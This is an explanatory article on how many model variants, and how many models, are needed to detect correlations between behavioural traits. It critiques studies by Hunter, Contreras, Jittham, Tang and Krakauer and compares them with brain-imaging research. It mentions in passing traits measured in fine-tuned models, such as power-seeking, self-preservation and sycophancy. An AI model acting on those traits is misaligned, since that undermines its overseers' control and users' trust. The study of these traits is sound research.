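If two traits are related only through one factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings on it. The table applies this rule to eight pairs of traits. The published loadings cover only each trait's main factor, so these figures leave out anything the traits share through the other two factors.

| Pair of traits | Implied correlation | Variants for 80% power |
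|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and care for the user | 0.73 | 13 |
| Honesty-humility and cooperation | 0.72 | 13 |
| Narcissism and power-seeking | 0.70 | 14 |
| Sycophancy and power-seeking | 0.59 | 20 |
| Care for animals and virtue ethics | 0.30 | 88 |
| Claims of sentience and pursuit of resources | 0.28 | 102 |
| Spitefulness and neuroticism | 0.19 | about 217 |
| Self-preservation and agreeableness | −0.06 | about 2,070 |

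The loadings come from real, noisy scores, so a study that used the same tests wouldn't need to add variants for noise.

Hunter and colleagues describe self-preservation as intrinsically related to power-seeking, yet its average loading on each of the three factors is at most 0.07 in absolute value. Together, the factors can therefore account for a correlation of at most about 0.12 between self-preservation and any other trait. The average loadings may be this small because self-preservation loaded on different factors in different models, so averaging cancelled out real relationships. A developer worried about self-preservation should test for it directly.

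All these correlations come from models that the researchers pushed hard towards one trait or another, which widens the spread of trait scores and strengthens r. When the spread narrows, the number of variants needed grows by a larger factor for weakly correlated pairs. If agreeableness varied half as much among ordinary variants, its correlation with care for the user would fall to 0.47, and detecting it would take about 33 variants instead of 13. If claims of sentience varied half as much, detecting their correlation with the pursuit of resources would take about 388 variants instead of 102.

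The extra spread also comes from a few extreme versions. In a typical run, the other traits moved about a quarter as much as the target trait. Only eight of the 89 versions of Qwen3.5-9B came from runs meant to strengthen sycophancy or power-seeking, so those eight could strongly influence the correlation between the two traits.

### Self-reports and behaviour in 25 models

Juan Manuel Contreras, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether language models behave the way they describe themselves. He gave 25 models from 17 developers a questionnaire about their own behaviour, 30 times each, and used the answers to score them on five traits, such as guardedness (a tendency to refuse or be cautious) and verbosity. The models then answered 20 everyday prompts five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses. Half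 of the models received at least 37 ratings.

The self-reports were very consistent, but the human ratings were noisy, with reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62. With 25 models, a study has 80% power only if the expected observed correlation is at least about 0.54. Dividing 0.54 by the factor by which noise shrinks each trait's correlation gives the true correlation needed for 80% power.

| Trait | Reliability of human ratings | Observed correlation with self-report | True correlation needed for 80% power |
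|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Deference | 0.31 | −0.10 | 0.98 |
| Guardedness | 0.62 | −0.14 | 0.69 |
| Boldness | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Verbosity | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.96 |

For deference and verbosity, self-reports would have had to match behaviour almost perfectly for the correlation to be detected. Contreras argues that correlations near zero are still informative because the ratings were reliable enough to allow much higher ones. This argument is fair for guardedness, where the 95% interval reaches only 0.16, or about 0.21 after correcting for noise. It is less convincing for deference, where the corresponding upper limit is 0.42.

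The verbosity result shows how fragile a correlation from 25 models can be. The correlation of 0.40 is just significant by the usual formula, which gives an interval from 0.01 to 0.69, but not by Contreras's bootstrap, which gives −0.18 to 0.70. The wider interval suggests that a few models have a large influence on the result. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.47 depending on which developer's models he left out.

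Contreras also calculated the correlation for verbosity separately for each of the 20 prompts. The correlations averaged 0.22, which was clearly above zero in a test that treated the prompts as independent. Because the same 25 models answered every prompt, the test is evidence that the pattern would hold for these models with new prompts, but not that it would hold for new models.

He estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. That is right if 0.40 is the observed correlation, which corresponds to a true correlation of 0.71 with ratings this noisy. Detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 157 models.

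The average correlation over the five traits is 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. It is more informative than any of the separate results because chance errors in the five correlations partly cancel out. If those errors were independent, the study would have 80% power to detect an average observed correlation of 0.27, or a true one of about 0.41. The top of the reported interval corresponds to a true average of about 0.28, so self-reports are at best a weak guide to these traits in general. An individual trait could still be an exception, and verbosity may be one.

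Responsiveness covers how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request. Self-reports of it correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but at 0.18 with people's ratings. Controlling for response length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't weaken the correlation with the judges. Contreras suggests that training may have given the judges and the models they rated a shared standard for how a helpful assistant sounds. If so, researchers who used only judge models would have concluded that self-reports of responsiveness work well.

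### Samples of 6, 79 and 39 models

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Thantham Jittham asks whether models that trust too easily have less room to become sycophantic. Six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. Jittham correlated how often each model called a review genuine with how often it gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. The correlation was −0.16, but it becomes +0.54 without GPT-4.1, which called 92.5% of the reviews genuine and rarely gave up a correct answer.

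Tang and colleagues' study of 79 models was much better placed to detect a correlation. Their simulations showed that a single test could detect a correlation of 0.31 between the measured scores. Because the overall scores had reliabilities of 0.57 for imagination and 0.77 for hallucination, the true correlation would have to be about 0.47 to produce a measured correlation of that size. The observed correlation was −0.41, meaning that more imaginative models tended to hallucinate less.

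However, when people rated the same outputs, the correlation across models was only −0.14 (interval −0.37 to 0.11). Tang and colleagues suggest that a single rating from 0 to 4 may be too coarse to reveal the relationship. Alternatively, their automatic scoring may create part of the correlation, because both scores come from the same response. Controlling for general ability also reduced the correlation from −0.41 to −0.09, though the measure of ability was based partly on the imagination scores.

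The 79 models also came from only 18 providers, and OpenAI supplied 18 of the models. Tang and colleagues scored the models in three ways. With the simplest method, six pairings of a type of imagination with a type of hallucination passed all the study's tests, but leaving out one provider left only one of the six. The other two methods kept at least 70% of their significant pairings whichever provider was left out.

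*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 to examine whether models that do well on one benchmark do well on others, as people tend to on intelligence tests. For the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, a single factor explained 90% of the variance, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.9. Nineteen models are plenty to detect a correlation that strong. Part of the correlation reflects progress over time, since later models are better at nearly everything.

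Krakauer then divided the models by release date. The average correlation was 0.90 among the eight models released before reasoning models arrived in late 2024 and 0.43 among the four released afterward. If these were single correlations rather than averages, a difference this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm the change.

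| Study | Models | Observed correlation | Smallest correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter and colleagues, sycophancy and power-seeking | 73 to 89 | 0.59 (from loadings) | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Tang and colleagues, imagination and hallucination | 79 | −0.41 | 0.31 |
| Contreras, average of five traits | 25 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Contreras, verbosity | 25 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Jittham, trust and sycophancy | 6 | −0.16 | 0.92 |
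| Krakauer, benchmarks since September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 (average) | 0.99 |

The limits in the last column apply to correlations between scores as measured, and are calculated as if the models were independent. Most of these samples contain related models, so the real limits are higher.

### Why significant results from small samples exaggerate

With 20 variants, a correlation is significant only if it is above 0.44 or below −0.44. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study of this size can detect it only by overestimating it by nearly half or more. The table covers other sample sizes for the same true correlation.

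| Variants | Smallest significant correlation | Power | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 13% | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 25% | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 85 | 0.21 | 80% | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 99% | 0.30 |

Small samples give roughly correct estimates on average, but the published estimates will be too high if only significant results are published. If ten groups each trained 20 variants and all published, the average of their results would be about right, but if only those with significant results published, readers would see two or three papers reporting correlations of around 0.55.

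Someone who then plans a replication to detect a correlation of 0.55 will train 24 variants. If the true correlation is 0.3, the replication has only a 29% chance of detecting it, and people may wrongly conclude from a failed replication that there is no correlation.

Searching through many pairs of traits makes the exaggeration worse. If a study of 20 variants measured 19 unrelated traits, the strongest of the 171 correlations would typically be about 0.6. A Bonferroni correction would protect against mistaking this chance correlation for a real one, but would raise the threshold for significance above 0.7. Any true correlation of 0.3 that passed this threshold would appear more than twice as strong as it is.

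Noise can look convincing, as one result in Contreras's study shows. When he used only the four prompts designed to bring out responsiveness, self-reports correlated with human ratings at −0.42, with an interval from −0.66 to −0.12. This would mean that models describing themselves as more responsive were less so. But the reliability of those ratings was −0.01, so they contained almost no information about which models were more responsive. Contreras rightly treats the result as only a hypothesis.

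Chance exaggeration probably doesn't explain Hunter and colleagues' strongest correlations. A correlation of 0.59 from 89 versions has an interval from 0.44 to 0.71. If those versions provide only as much information as 53 independent ones, the interval runs from 0.38 to 0.74. Both intervals understate the uncertainty about whether the correlation applies to ordinary variants.

### What happened in brain research

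Researchers who look for correlations between people's brains and their abilities or mental health have had the same problem on a much larger scale. They measure features such as the thickness of the brain's outer layer, or how closely activity in two regions rises and falls together, and correlate these with test scores. Scanning costs about $1,000 an hour, and the typical brain-imaging study scans about 25 people.

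Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used three datasets covering about 50,000 people to estimate the size of the correlations. In their main sample of 3,928 children, half of the correlations were 0.01 or smaller in size, and only 1% were above 0.06. The largest that held up in a separate sample was 0.16, whereas smaller studies had often reported correlations above 0.2.

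The researchers then drew smaller samples from the same data to simulate studies by separate research groups. With 25 people, the 99% interval around a correlation extended 0.52 on either side, so two groups could easily reach opposite conclusions. Even with 1,000 people, studies missed at least 75% of the correlations that were significant in the full sample, and half of the significant results overstated the correlation at least twofold. With fewer than 500 people, only about 5% of significant results remained significant in a new sample of the same size.

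Measurement noise was only part of the reason the observed correlations were small. Brain thickness measurements had a reliability above 0.96 and the main behavioural scores had a reliability of 0.90 or higher, so the true correlations with thickness must also be small.

Detecting a correlation of 0.06 took about 2,200 people, or 9,500 with a correction for the number of tests. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025) warn in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies* that replication rates estimated from existing data can be biased. The 2,200 figure doesn't depend on such estimates, because Fisher's formula gives almost the same number.

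Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, agree that studies of one brain feature at a time need very large samples, but object to extending this conclusion to studies that combine many features into one prediction. Marek and colleagues had tested such predictions partly on the same people used to build them, which makes predictions look more accurate than they are. When Spisak and colleagues tested predictions this way on shuffled data, where there was nothing to predict, they still got correlations of about 0.5.

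They removed the exaggeration with cross-validation, which builds the prediction on some people and tests it on others. When they also changed the prediction method, samples of 75 to 500 were enough for five of the six characteristics they tested, mostly cognitive abilities. They caution that their data were of unusually high quality and that the sample size needed depends mainly on the true strength of the relationship.

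The same approach could help predict power-seeking from other traits. Based on Hunter and colleagues' loadings, the best combination of the other six traits on the same factor would correlate with power-seeking at about 0.77, compared with 0.59 for sycophancy alone. Researchers would have to test the combination on variants from recipes they hadn't used to build it, because otherwise it could succeed merely by identifying variants from a recipe it was built on.

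Trait studies are unlikely to need thousands of variants unless the correlations among ordinary variants are as weak as those in brain research. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* that study design, as well as sample size, can make results more repeatable. Researchers who fine-tune models can make their variants differ more from each other, as long as they report how much spread they created, while brain researchers can choose whom to scan but can't make people differ more.
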